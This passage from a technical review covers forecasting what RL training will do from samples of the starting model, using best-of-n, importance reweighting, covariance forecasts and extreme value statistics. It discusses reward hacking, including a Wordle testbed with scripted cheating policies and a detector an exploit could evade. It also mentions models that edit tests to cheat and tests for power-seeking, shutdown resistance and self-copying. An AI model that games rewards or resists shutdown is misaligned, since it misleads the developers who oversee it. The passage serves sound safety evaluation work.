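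A larger best-of-n test would not have been practical. Generating and scoring 12,500 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. At the same GPU time per output, ten more nats would take about 15 million GPU-hours.

### How many samples is one trained output worth?

Bhatnagar measured the gap between selection and training as an *exchange rate*, the smallest n at which best-of-n from the starting model is correct as often as a single output from the trained one. The starting model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. The trained model was the same generator after RL, with a reward from an object detector that checked whether the image matched the prompt. The 398 test prompts asked for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions.

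With a perfect picker, which always selects a correct image if there is one, the overall exchange rate was 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The rate varied widely by prompt. It was 3.9 for prompts that did not specify a position, but even 32 images were not enough for prompts that did. It was 6.3 for prompts with objects the reward's detector covered and 22.4 for prompts with new objects. The new-object rate is high partly because the trained model was right 93% of the time, and the starting model's curve flattens near the top.

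People who checked the images confirmed the split by position. For prompts without a position, they found a correct image among three from the starting model about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts with a position, they found a correct image among eight from the starting model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

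No picker is perfect in practice, and the training reward is the more relevant picker for forecasting RL. On prompts with known objects, using that reward to choose the best of 16 samples raised accuracy from 27.2% to 43.2%, but training with it reached 54.6%. Choosing the best of 32 also fell short of the trained model's accuracy.

No single n could represent the effect of this training run, because the effect varied widely between prompts. RL multiplied the odds of success by about six on average, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation in that factor between prompts.

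Bhatnagar also looked for overoptimisation, using a general vision-language model to pick the best sample. Over all prompts, accuracy was still rising at n = 32. On the new-object prompts, accuracy peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32. The decline is very small, and RL had optimised a different reward, so it is not a sign that the trained model will fail.

The choice of gold measure matters more than this decline. A judge similar to the picker passed 34.7% of the wrong images that best-of-16 had selected, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained model. Selection had favoured mistakes that such judges overlook. That judge scored the two methods almost equally, whereas people preferred the trained model by 5.5 points. A tester who scores best-of-n outputs with a judge too similar to the reward model could miss the peak.

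Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, report a far larger advantage for RL. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write code that draws a described picture, rewarding similarity between the picture and the description. They compared later versions of the model with the version at training step 30, taking each version's best score from the same number of attempts. They estimate that the early version would need between a million and a hundred million attempts to catch up, which corresponds to about 13 to 17 nats.

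Both models get n attempts in this estimate, so it is not an exchange rate in Bhatnagar's sense. Matching a single output from the later model would take fewer samples. Chen and colleagues also extrapolated straight lines to reach the million-sample figure, rather than drawing that many samples, and they measured success by the training reward itself. The model did improve on tests of composition scored by a separate judge, from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. But the million-sample figure describes how far RL raised the proxy reward, which an optimiser can also raise by exploiting a flaw in it.

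### Can training reach what sampling cannot?

Best-of-n can reveal a trained model's behaviour in advance only if the starting model sometimes shows it. Researchers disagree about how often RL produces behaviour that the starting model doesn't show. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) describes the two positions on RL that rewards only a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model solves more problems than the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts, and can solve nearly all the problems the trained one can. Others report that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve.

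Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, which already wrote out long reasoning. Each model answered physics and mathematics problems eight times. Yang counted a problem as newly reached if the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong while the trained model solved it. This can easily happen by chance, so Yang subtracted the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeded. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

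Further checks ruled out most of the trained model's apparent discoveries. Of 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in one comparison, the starting model solved 87 when it got 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when Yang regenerated the answers, nine differed only in the form of the answer, and the remaining three were real discoveries. Yang also looked for the reasoning steps that made the trained model right more often. Readers judged 26 of these steps decisive, and all 26 appeared in the starting model's samples.

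Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of outputs a model produces. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that best-of-n results for large n get worse after RL with automatic checks, and proposes training for the best of several outputs instead.

Bhatnagar's image results are more mixed. With up to 128 attempts on each of 398 prompts, the trained model solved 20 that the starting model did not, and failed on three that the starting model solved. Given 1,024 attempts on those 20, the starting model solved ten. Eight of the remaining ten asked for unusual colours as well as a position, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

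A language model gives nearly every possible output some probability, so what matters for an evaluation is how many samples it takes to find a behaviour. Yang's results are encouraging because they suggest that a few dozen samples would already have turned up much of what outcome-based RL makes common. However, they concern correct solutions, and exploits may be easier or harder to find. A model that can edit a test may need less skill to cheat than to solve the problem. An all-or-nothing reward can also reinforce only complete successes, while a learned reward model often gives partial credit for length, tone or formatting. RL can then accumulate small changes, as in the example of the three habits, so RL against a reward model may go further beyond what sampling finds than RL on outcome rewards does.

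### Softer selection

In *soft best-of-n*, the tester draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. A very low τ gives plain best-of-n, and a very high τ makes all n outputs about equally likely to be picked. Soft best-of-n is closer than the plain version to KL-penalised training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely without ruling out the others.

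Aminian and colleagues prove that if scores span a range R, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/τ)) ).

This never exceeds R/τ, however large n is. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty of β = τ. In the one-in-1,000 example with n = 5,000, soft best-of-n selects the worthless output about 2% of the time if it outscores the good ones by 3τ, and 94% of the time if it outscores them by 10τ. These rates nearly match the 2% and 96% calculated earlier for KL-penalised training.

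A tester could use this to compare values of β before training. It works only when n is large enough for the sample to include the outputs the penalty would favour. RL may also stop well short of the ideal policy or move in directions unrelated to reward.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret of both methods. The bound for plain best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest squared error on any output. The bound for soft best-of-n uses an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and it can be lower when the reward model is poor. A lower upper bound does not prove lower regret, so they ran a small experiment with a one-billion-parameter language model, two reward models and another language model as judge. With the weaker reward model, results from plain best-of-n declined at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. Plain best-of-n is therefore the harsher test of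 a reward model, while soft best-of-n is closer to how a developer with a KL penalty would use the reward model.

### A reward model that prefers mistakes

A developer may watch only the proxy reward during selection, because gold rewards are expensive, and so may miss a fall in the quality of the selected outputs. In one experiment, weak language models wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a classifier learned to distinguish solutions with correct answers from the rest. When the classifier selected the best of n solutions, the share with correct answers often rose at first and then fell as n increased.

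The second part of the experiment made the reward deliberately misaligned. It combined the weak classifier's score with a small negative weight on the score of a stronger classifier:

(1 − ε) · weak score − ε · strong score.

Even a tiny ε sharply reduced the share of correct answers but hardly changed the weak score of the selected solutions, so a developer who relied on that score would not have noticed the drop. A large pool contains many solutions that the weak classifier rates almost equally, and the second term selects the wrong ones among them.

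This is an artificial worst case, since reward models do not normally contain a strong judge working in reverse. The experiment also involved no training, so it does not show whether a model would learn to make such mistakes under RL. It does show that a best-of-n curve is only as informative as its gold measure, even when the proxy reward looks stable.

### Selection works on one prompt at a time

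Developers should take a fall in gold reward at a modest n as a serious warning, because an RL run as large as R1-Zero's would soon sample the same overrated outputs. A curve still rising at n = 1,000 is much weaker evidence that RL will keep raising gold reward, because such a run can also find exploits too rare to appear in the test.

RL can also carry a behaviour from one prompt to another, which best-of-n cannot do because it selects separately for each prompt. In Bhatnagar's tests with new objects, RL raised accuracy on prompts that specified the objects' positions from 22.0% to 92.4%, even though the detector that supplied the training reward could not recognise those objects. Always choosing the best of 32 images from the starting model reached 84.2%.

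An exploit could spread in the same way. Suppose 1% of prompts are vulnerable, and the exploit appears in 10% of outputs on those prompts and in one output in a million on the others. Best-of-100 selects it nearly every time on the vulnerable prompts and almost never elsewhere, so the average exploit rate is about 1%. A policy that learns the exploit on the vulnerable prompts and applies it everywhere could reach 100%. A tester who also plots the curve for each prompt or type of task would see where best-of-n already selects the exploit.

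## Can samples from the starting model be reweighted to stand for the trained one?

A tester can average the gold reward of all the outputs, using the same weights that soft best-of-n uses to pick one at random. Once people or a strong judge have labelled a single set of outputs, the tester can use it to forecast the trained policy's gold reward at every strength of KL penalty. The forecast is useful only while the outputs the trained policy would produce are well represented among the starting policy's samples.

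### The best policy under a KL penalty

KL-penalised training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where r is the proxy reward and π₀ the starting policy. Adding a little probability to output y changes this total at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. If the rate were higher for one output than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would raise the total. At the optimum π*, the rate must therefore be the same for every output, which means that

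r(y) − β ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) = V

for some constant V. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, derive this condition for language models. Solving it for π* gives the formula used in earlier sections:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Statisticians call this an *exponential tilt*. Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Each prompt has its own Z, so a tester has to reweight the outputs to each prompt separately.

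### An average with unequal weights

The importance weight of an output under the tilt is e^(r/β)/Z. For n sampled outputs with proxy rewards rᵢ and gold rewards gᵢ, the estimated gold reward of the trained policy is

Σ e^(rᵢ/β) gᵢ / Σ e^(rᵢ/β).

Z cancels, so the tester needs only the two rewards of each output and no probabilities from the model.

Suppose the five outputs from the best-of-n example, with gold rewards of 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, have proxy rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their plain average gold reward is 0.40. The weighted average is 0.43 for β = 4, 0.42 for β = 2, 0.32 for β = 1 and 0.13 for β = 0.5. Reweighting therefore predicts that a weak push (large β) will help slightly and a strong one (small β) will do harm, as with best-of-n.

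As β falls, the estimate depends on fewer and fewer outputs. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of output i. It equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single output has nearly all the weight. In the example it is 4.5 for β = 4 and 1.3 for β = 0.5. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, recommend watching this number whenever a team evaluates a new policy on an old policy's data.

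As the sample grows, nₑ/n approaches one divided by the average importance weight over the trained policy's outputs. The same average appears in Huang and colleagues' bound on error. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the required sample size in terms of the χ² divergence, which is this average minus one.

### How fast the weights collapse

The loss is easy to calculate if the starting policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution. Let s be their standard deviation divided by β. The tilt then raises the average proxy reward by s standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting policy is s²/2 and the average importance weight is e^(s²), so

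nₑ/n = e^(−2·KL).

With 10,000 samples, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 183 at 2 nats and 0.45 at 5 nats. The effective sample size calculated from real weights can't fall below one, so at 5 nats even that diagnostic is inaccurate.

This formula may be too pessimistic, because it is based on the variance of the weights. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that roughly e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient under fairly general conditions. At 5 nats that is about 148 samples, whereas the variance formula gives about 22,000 for an effective sample size of one. Extremely rare outputs with enormous weights make the variance this large, and an estimate can usually be close to the truth without them.

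The required number of samples can differ greatly from e^KL, by a factor that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies among the trained policy's outputs. If that logarithm is normally distributed and the KL is 5 nats, allowing for one standard deviation multiplies the number of samples by 24, from 148 to about 3,500.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that an estimate of an event's probability converges to the right value if and only if the weight of a typical target output in which the event occurs becomes negligible compared with n. The next table applies the same idea to the normal case. Its last column shows how often the trained policy's output would score above a level that only one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs exceeds.

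| KL from starting policy | Effective sample size from 10,000 | Trained outputs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1,353 | 1% |
| 2 nats | 183 | 4% |
| 5 nats | 0.45 | 29% |
| 10 nats | 0.00002 | 77% |
| 20 nats | practically 0 | over 99% |

At 5 nats, 10,000 samples still represent most of what the trained policy does, though poorly at the top. At 10 nats they miss most of it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an alternative effective sample size based on KL divergence, which in the normal case gives 1,353 at 2 nats and 67 at 5. For the same data at 5 nats, the usual measure can give less than one.

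Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example with independent choices, which resembles a text made of many tokens. Suppose a tester records sequences of 100 fair coin tosses and reweights them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The change is 0.08 nats per toss, or 8.2 nats over the sequence. Reweighting then takes about 3,700 sequences by the KL rule and about 2.8 million by the variance rule. For 500 tosses, it takes about 10¹⁸ sequences even by the KL rule.

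### Outputs that the starting model never produced

An output missing from the sample adds nothing to either sum, whatever its weight would have been. Beh and colleagues point out that if a kind of output has probability q under the sampling distribution, an estimate of its frequency from n samples is zero with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

The worthless output described earlier has a starting probability of one in a million, but the trained policy produces it 99.8% of the time if it outscores the good outputs by 20β. A tester who draws 10,000 outputs from the starting model has a 99% chance of missing it, and would then forecast that the trained policy never produces it. If the good outputs all score the same, their weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000 despite the miss.

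With a margin of 10β, the true figure is 2%, but the tester still forecasts 0% in most samples. In the 1% of samples that include the output, the forecast is usually 69%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking what share of the total weight belongs to the largest single weight, and accepting the estimate only if this share is small on average, for example below 1%. They show that this check fails in a similar case, where one rarely sampled point has half the target's probability, because the points that are sampled all have equal weights. They also prove that the more common check, the estimated variance, can look acceptable at a sample size that does not depend on the distributions involved. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a simulation of up to a million sequences, even at sample sizes where the estimate was badly wrong.

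When overoptimisation occurs, outputs missing from the sample tend to make the forecast too optimistic. The forecast is a weighted average of the sampled gold rewards, so it can't go outside their range. If gold reward starts to fall only at proxy rewards higher than any in the sample, no choice of β will show the fall.

### From weights to covariances

At values of β used in practice, a small difference in reward can put nearly all the weight on one output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, train with β = 0.005 on rewards scaled to a standard deviation of about one. An output whose reward is 0.05 higher than another's therefore gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight. They drew 16 outputs per prompt, and reweighting those would do little more than pick the highest-scoring one.

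They use a first-order approximation instead. Suppose a policy is optimal for one reward model, and the developer changes each output's reward by a small amount Δr. The new weights are proportional to e^(Δr/β), which is approximately 1 + Δr/β. Substituting this into the weighted average of any feature f, such as the number of headings in a response, gives

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, Δr) / β.

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to gain reward from the edit. The tester calculates it over the responses to each prompt, then averages across prompts.

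The formula also works for a policy that is far from optimal. One small policy gradient step changes the average of f by approximately the learning rate times the covariance of f with the reward. Early in training, the total change is therefore approximately the same covariance multiplied by the learning rate and the number of steps, instead of by 1/β.

No output gets an enormous weight in a covariance, so 16 outputs per prompt over a few hundred prompts can be enough. But the approximation holds only for small changes. In the one-in-1,000 example with a margin of 10β, the covariance formula predicts a rise in worthless outputs from 0.1% to 1.1%. The exact tilt gives 96%, because the odds grow exponentially with the margin and the formula is only a linear approximation.

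### Fifty-four runs with forecasts fixed beforehand

Wang and colleagues tested the covariance forecast on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The proxy reward model came from the same Qwen3 base network and was trained on 3,000 preference pairs. Two stronger reward models supplied the gold reward. The experiment started from six policies that had already been through 600 steps of RL and had learned to format heavily, with about 16 headings or bold phrases and 15 list markers in a typical response.

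To change the reward in a controlled way, the researchers retrained the reward model on pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, such as the same answer with and without its headings. They altered the labels on these pairs to raise or lower the reward for that feature. The four features were headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. Eight edited reward models combined higher and lower values for these features. A ninth, the placebo, went through the same retraining with labels that reproduced the original scores.

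The researchers first trained each of the six policies for 50 more steps with the placebo. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with every reward model and calculated all the forecasts. They fixed the forecasts before training each policy for 200 steps with each of the nine reward models, 54 runs in total. They measured the effect of an edit as the difference between its run and the placebo run that started from the same policy.

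Under two of the edited reward models, responses grew until 30% and 48% hit the length limit. A rule set in advance excluded these two models from the main analysis. The other six gave 24 changes to predict, one for each combination of edit and feature. For 20 of these changes, the forecast had the same direction at all six starting policies, and all 20 directions were right at the end of training.

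The forecasts also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. This figure is less strictly a prediction, because the researchers fitted one scaling factor per feature after the runs. Excluding some edits did not inflate it, since it is 83% with all eight included.

A more obvious method did worse. The researchers deleted each feature from responses, measured how much each edited reward model changed the feature's value, and used those measurements to predict how the policy would change. This explained 50% of the changes overall, and only 7% of the changes in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. An edit that favours headings can also raise the scores of the longer responses in which headings appear. The covariance includes such side effects without anyone having to list them in advance, because it uses the whole change in each response's reward.

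Wang and colleagues then tried the edit that developers make most often, replacing the reward model with a better one. They used three replacements, trained on more data or on a different base network, and kept the scaling factors from the first experiment. This was a stricter test than the one that produced the 82% figure. All seven consistent forecasts of direction were right, and the forecasts explained 66% of the size of the changes. In another set of runs with group relative policy optimisation, all 22 consistent forecasts of direction were right after an adjustment for how that algorithm normalises rewards.

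Most of the features in these tests were common, but only 3% of responses had a resource list. Relative to its covariance, that feature moved about a tenth as far as headings, list markers and length did. It may therefore be easier to forecast which way a rare behaviour will change than how much it will change.

### A ranking that reversed

The same calculation works with the gap between proxy and gold reward in place of a feature. If responses with a large gap tend to gain reward from an edit, the gap should grow. Developers care about this forecast more than one about headings, because it predicts overoptimisation without requiring them to guess what form it will take.

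Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost exactly in order of their observed effects on the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The edit forecast to do best reduced the gap most at first, by 0.03 standard deviations, but ended with the largest increase, 0.23. The forecasts for headings, list markers and length still held at that point.

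A short trial run would have misled a developer just as badly, because the observed order at step 25 was also nearly the opposite of the order at step 200. The reversal also appeared when the researchers equalised the spread of rewards between reward models, and when they used group relative policy optimisation.

The three real replacements did not reverse. All nine forecasts of the gap's direction, for three replacements at three starting policies, were right early on, and the order of the replacements was still right at step 200. Wang and colleagues note that the edits with the greatest late drift lowered the value of headings, and none of the replacements did. Another reason may be that the forecast for the best replacement was about seven times as large as that for any of the six edits, so later effects would have had to be much larger to reverse it. Three replacements would also fall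 into the right order by chance one time in six.

The researchers looked for the cause of the reversal after the fact and found that the late growth in the gap tracked the KL divergence each policy had built up beyond the placebo. Policies moved furthest when an edit lowered the value of headings, and their use of headings then fell by two to three times the forecast amount. In a follow-up experiment planned in advance, policies again moved further after a cut in value than after a rise, but gold reward did not fall with distance, so the explanation is uncertain.

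The follow-up did show that the covariance changes during training. The researchers recalculated it at step 400 from the trained policies' responses. Where the value of formatting had been cut, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 and reversed at β = 0.005. The researchers cannot yet predict these changes at the start of training, so they recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint.

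The forecast of the gap is also a weaker guide to quality, because a repair to a reward model can shrink the gap mainly by holding down the proxy reward. The researchers applied the forecast to 13 earlier repair attempts whose results they already knew. It ranked the effects on the gap almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, but the correlation for gold reward was only 0.40.

### Training stops short of the optimum

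The tilt describes the best policy under the KL penalty, which real training may not reach. With β = 0.005, the scaling factor in the covariance formula should be 1/β = 200 at the optimum, but the fitted factors after 200 steps were between 41 and 49.

Training for more steps did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues raised the value of headings and list markers and trained for 400 steps with three settings of β. If training had reached the optimum, cutting β to a quarter should have made the final change four times as large, but it less than doubled, from 3.9 to 7.4 extra formatting elements per response. The initial speed of the change hardly depended on β, as expected from the learning-rate version of the formula.

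The researchers suggest that the optimisation has a hidden pull towards the starting policy, equivalent to adding about 0.0065 to β. This pull could come from clipping the updates, or from training in finite steps when the theory assumes continuous change. In a later test they found a smaller extra pull, 0.003, after a rise in value and none after a cut, so no single correction to β would have worked for both.

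A tester who reweights samples with the nominal β may therefore forecast too much change. If the change is harmful, the error is on the cautious side, but it still makes the predicted timing of a failure unreliable. All these figures come from one small policy, and almost all from one family of reward models. Nobody has shown that the same scaling factors apply to another training set-up, so a developer would probably have to measure them on an earlier edit, as Wang and colleagues advise.

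### Collapsed weights as an alarm

After training, a tester can compute the exact weight π(y)/π₀(y) of every old output from the trained policy's probabilities instead of relying on the tilt. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such weights to estimate a new policy's reward from data that an older policy produced. It is popular where trying a new policy is expensive or risky, as in advertising or customer support.

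Karampatziakis and colleagues used reweighting for Microsoft's support bot, which chooses between a small number of replies and clarifying questions. In their example, there are 20 possible actions and the old policy picks at random 10% of the time, so each action other than its top choice has a probability of 0.5%. If a new policy always takes one of those actions on half of the inputs, that action gets a weight of 200 there, and the effective sample size falls to 1% of the data. In response, they explored among plausible actions and penalised new policies for moving away from the old one. The penalty raised the effective sample size up to fivefold with little effect on average reward.

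A language model chooses hundreds of tokens per response, and the response's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Cao and colleagues note that the variance of this product typically grows exponentially with the response's length, which makes such weights impractical for training language models.

The collapse may still be informative. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested this with a half-billion-parameter language model that plays Wordle, a game of guessing a secret word in six turns. The model could guess only 156 words, so its probabilities were exact. The proxy reward gave too much credit for letters in the wrong position, and the gold reward was higher for faster solutions. The data were 2,000 games played by an honestly trained policy that sometimes guessed at random. The author decided in advance to distrust any estimate with an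 effective sample size below 5% of the games.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Estimated proxy reward | Measured proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different training | 64% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, did not hack | 48% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse on both rewards | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better on both rewards | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Three reward-hacking policies | 0% | 0.321, 0.507, 0.525 | 0.443, 0.524, 0.525 |

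Every estimate with an effective sample size above the threshold was within about 0.02 of the measured value. All three hacking policies fell below the threshold, which correctly indicated that the old games could not be used to evaluate them. But the policy that had really improved also fell below it, and the one that had become worse did not. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to test a policy directly, but it is not evidence that the policy is hacking.

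The study also compared one hacking policy with an honest one whose weights had a similar variance. None of six statistics, including the effective sample size, met a standard set in advance for detecting hacking rather than distance. The share of a policy's guesses that the old policy almost never made looked more promising as a measure. It was at most 5% for the honest policies, 12% for the worse policy and 15% to 16% for the hacking policies. An exploit that used only familiar words would evade this measure, and the study did not include one.

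This exploratory study used a single random seed. Seven attempts to produce hacking through RL had failed, so the author created the hacking policies by training the model to imitate a scripted cheat. Policies that learn an exploit gradually may stay closer to the starting model.

Exact weights also allow a check that the tilt does not. The average of π(y)/π₀(y) over many starting outputs should be close to one. If it is much lower, the sample lacks outputs that the trained policy often produces. In the one-in-a-million example with a margin of 20β, the average is 0.002 if the worthless output is missing, even though the effective sample size looks perfect. Chatterjee and Diaconis's proof shows that the average is likely to fall short of one when the sample is much smaller than e^KL.

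These alarms can only be computed after training, because they require the new policy's probabilities. For a language model, generating new responses usually requires far fewer resources than judging them, so the alarm is most practical for deciding when a developer can no longer rely on gold labels collected for an earlier checkpoint.

### A reach of a few nats

Reweighting n samples can't represent a policy more than ln n nats from the starting model, because the distance is ln n when one sample has all the weight. For 10,000 samples the limit is 9.2 nats, about one nat more than best-of-10,000 reaches, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before that. The advantage of reweighting over best-of-n is that a developer can compare many values of β without new samples or labels.

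The RL runs by Wang and colleagues moved much further from the starting model. After the two edits that lowered the value of headings, the policies ended at least 0.07 nats per token away from it, or about 35 nats for a 500-token response. No sample of feasible size could be reweighted to represent those policies' full distribution of responses. The covariance forecast still correctly predicted which way the common features would change, because the average number of headings is far easier to predict than the full distribution.

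Foster and colleagues prove that a better algorithm cannot always make up for poor coverage. For a simple class of policies, any method that finds a nearly optimal KL-penalised policy by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least on the order of the largest importance weight or e^(R/β), whichever is smaller, where R is the range of the reward. This holds even if the method can also sample from other policies in the class. Real rewards often give partial credit and can be much easier to optimise than the worst case.

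Reweighting can cover a larger total change in the policy if the developer trains in stages and draws fresh samples at each one. When rewards are normally distributed, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in reward, so four stages of 2 nats each move the policy 32 nats from the original. Each stage needs new gold labels, and each forecast covers only the next stage. The tester will still miss a flaw that is too rare to appear in the current samples, unless they draw from a model altered to produce it more often.

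## Can extreme value statistics forecast failures beyond the sample?

Reweighting cannot give an estimate more extreme than the most extreme output in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is meant to estimate values beyond that limit. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of records. Similarly, a tester could try a thousand queries and use the theory to estimate how a model will behave on the worst of a million.

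### A limit theorem for maxima

Suppose a tester takes the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. Fisher and Tippett found, and Gnedenko later formalised, that under mild conditions the distribution of this maximum approaches a standard shape as n grows, once the tester has shifted and rescaled it. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, gives the shape in one formula:

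probability that the maximum is below x = exp( −(1 + γx)^(−1/γ) ).

The value of γ depends on the tail of the original distribution, and its sign determines which of three families applies. A positive γ gives a Fréchet distribution, which arises when the tail falls off as a power law. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, ten times as many draws multiply the typical maximum by about 2.2. When γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. This arises from normal and exponential distributions, and from some heavy-tailed ones such as the log-normal. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, ten times as many draws add about 2.3 to the typical maximum. A negative γ gives a Weibull distribution, where the maximum approaches a fixed upper limit as the number of draws grows.

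The limit depends only on the tail, so a forecaster can fit a curve to the highest values alone. A curve fitted to all the data mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, and a small misfit there can become a very large error in the tail.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They recorded each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour, whereas an ordinary safety test records only whether the behaviour appeared. Knowing p distinguishes between queries even if none of them produced the behaviour in the test. For example, a query with p = 0.001 is a thousand times more likely to produce it per output than one with p = 0.000001.

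They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Far out in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so solving the line for ψ gives

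ψ = −(ln n + b) / a,

and p = exp(−e^(−ψ)) turns the answer back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.01. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so ten times as many queries add 0.41 to the highest score. Two more increases of that size give a score of −0.72 at 100,000 queries, which corresponds to a forecast of p = 0.13. The forecast for a million queries is p = 0.26. Extrapolating the tenfold rise in the raw probabilities instead would give p = 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible p = 10 at a million.

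The solution printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed, probably by mistake. In this example, it would give 99% for 100,000 queries instead of 13%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the correct form.

A language model's scores need not have a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues support the assumption by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's average prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training. Searching n queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst query might fall as a power of n. This makes the straight line plausible, but the evidence for it is how well the forecasts worked.

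### Forecasts against outcomes

The main test used requests for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries from one fixed instruction. The behaviour tested was usually one specific harmful sentence, because a tester can compute a sentence's probability without sampling. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude chat models and their base models.

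Forecasts from the line through the tail were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The baseline was also more dangerous because it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail forecasts. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the tail forecasts' error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but the baseline's by only 0.08.

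An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, and the errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude.

The next table adds their other tests. Errors are average absolute errors in orders of magnitude.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the tail | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
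|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The third row matters because many small risks add up, even if no single query looks dangerous.

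For the last two rows, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and asked questions with two possible answers. In one answer, the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The errors in the fourth row are very small partly because some probabilities were already high in the test. Where no test prompt had passed 50%, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. When the researchers averaged the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

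A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient or technique. Their forecast of the highest probability of such an output in deployment was off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no deployment query would be worse than the worst test query. When the probability exceeded 50% for a deployment query but not for any test query, the forecast also exceeded 50% three times out of four. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries because sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines extreme value theory with a way to estimate each query's risk using less compute.

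The forecasts were less useful for ranking models. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a cheaper model that could write many queries or a more expensive one that could write fewer would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

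In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues assume this and did not study what happens if the pools differ. They point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

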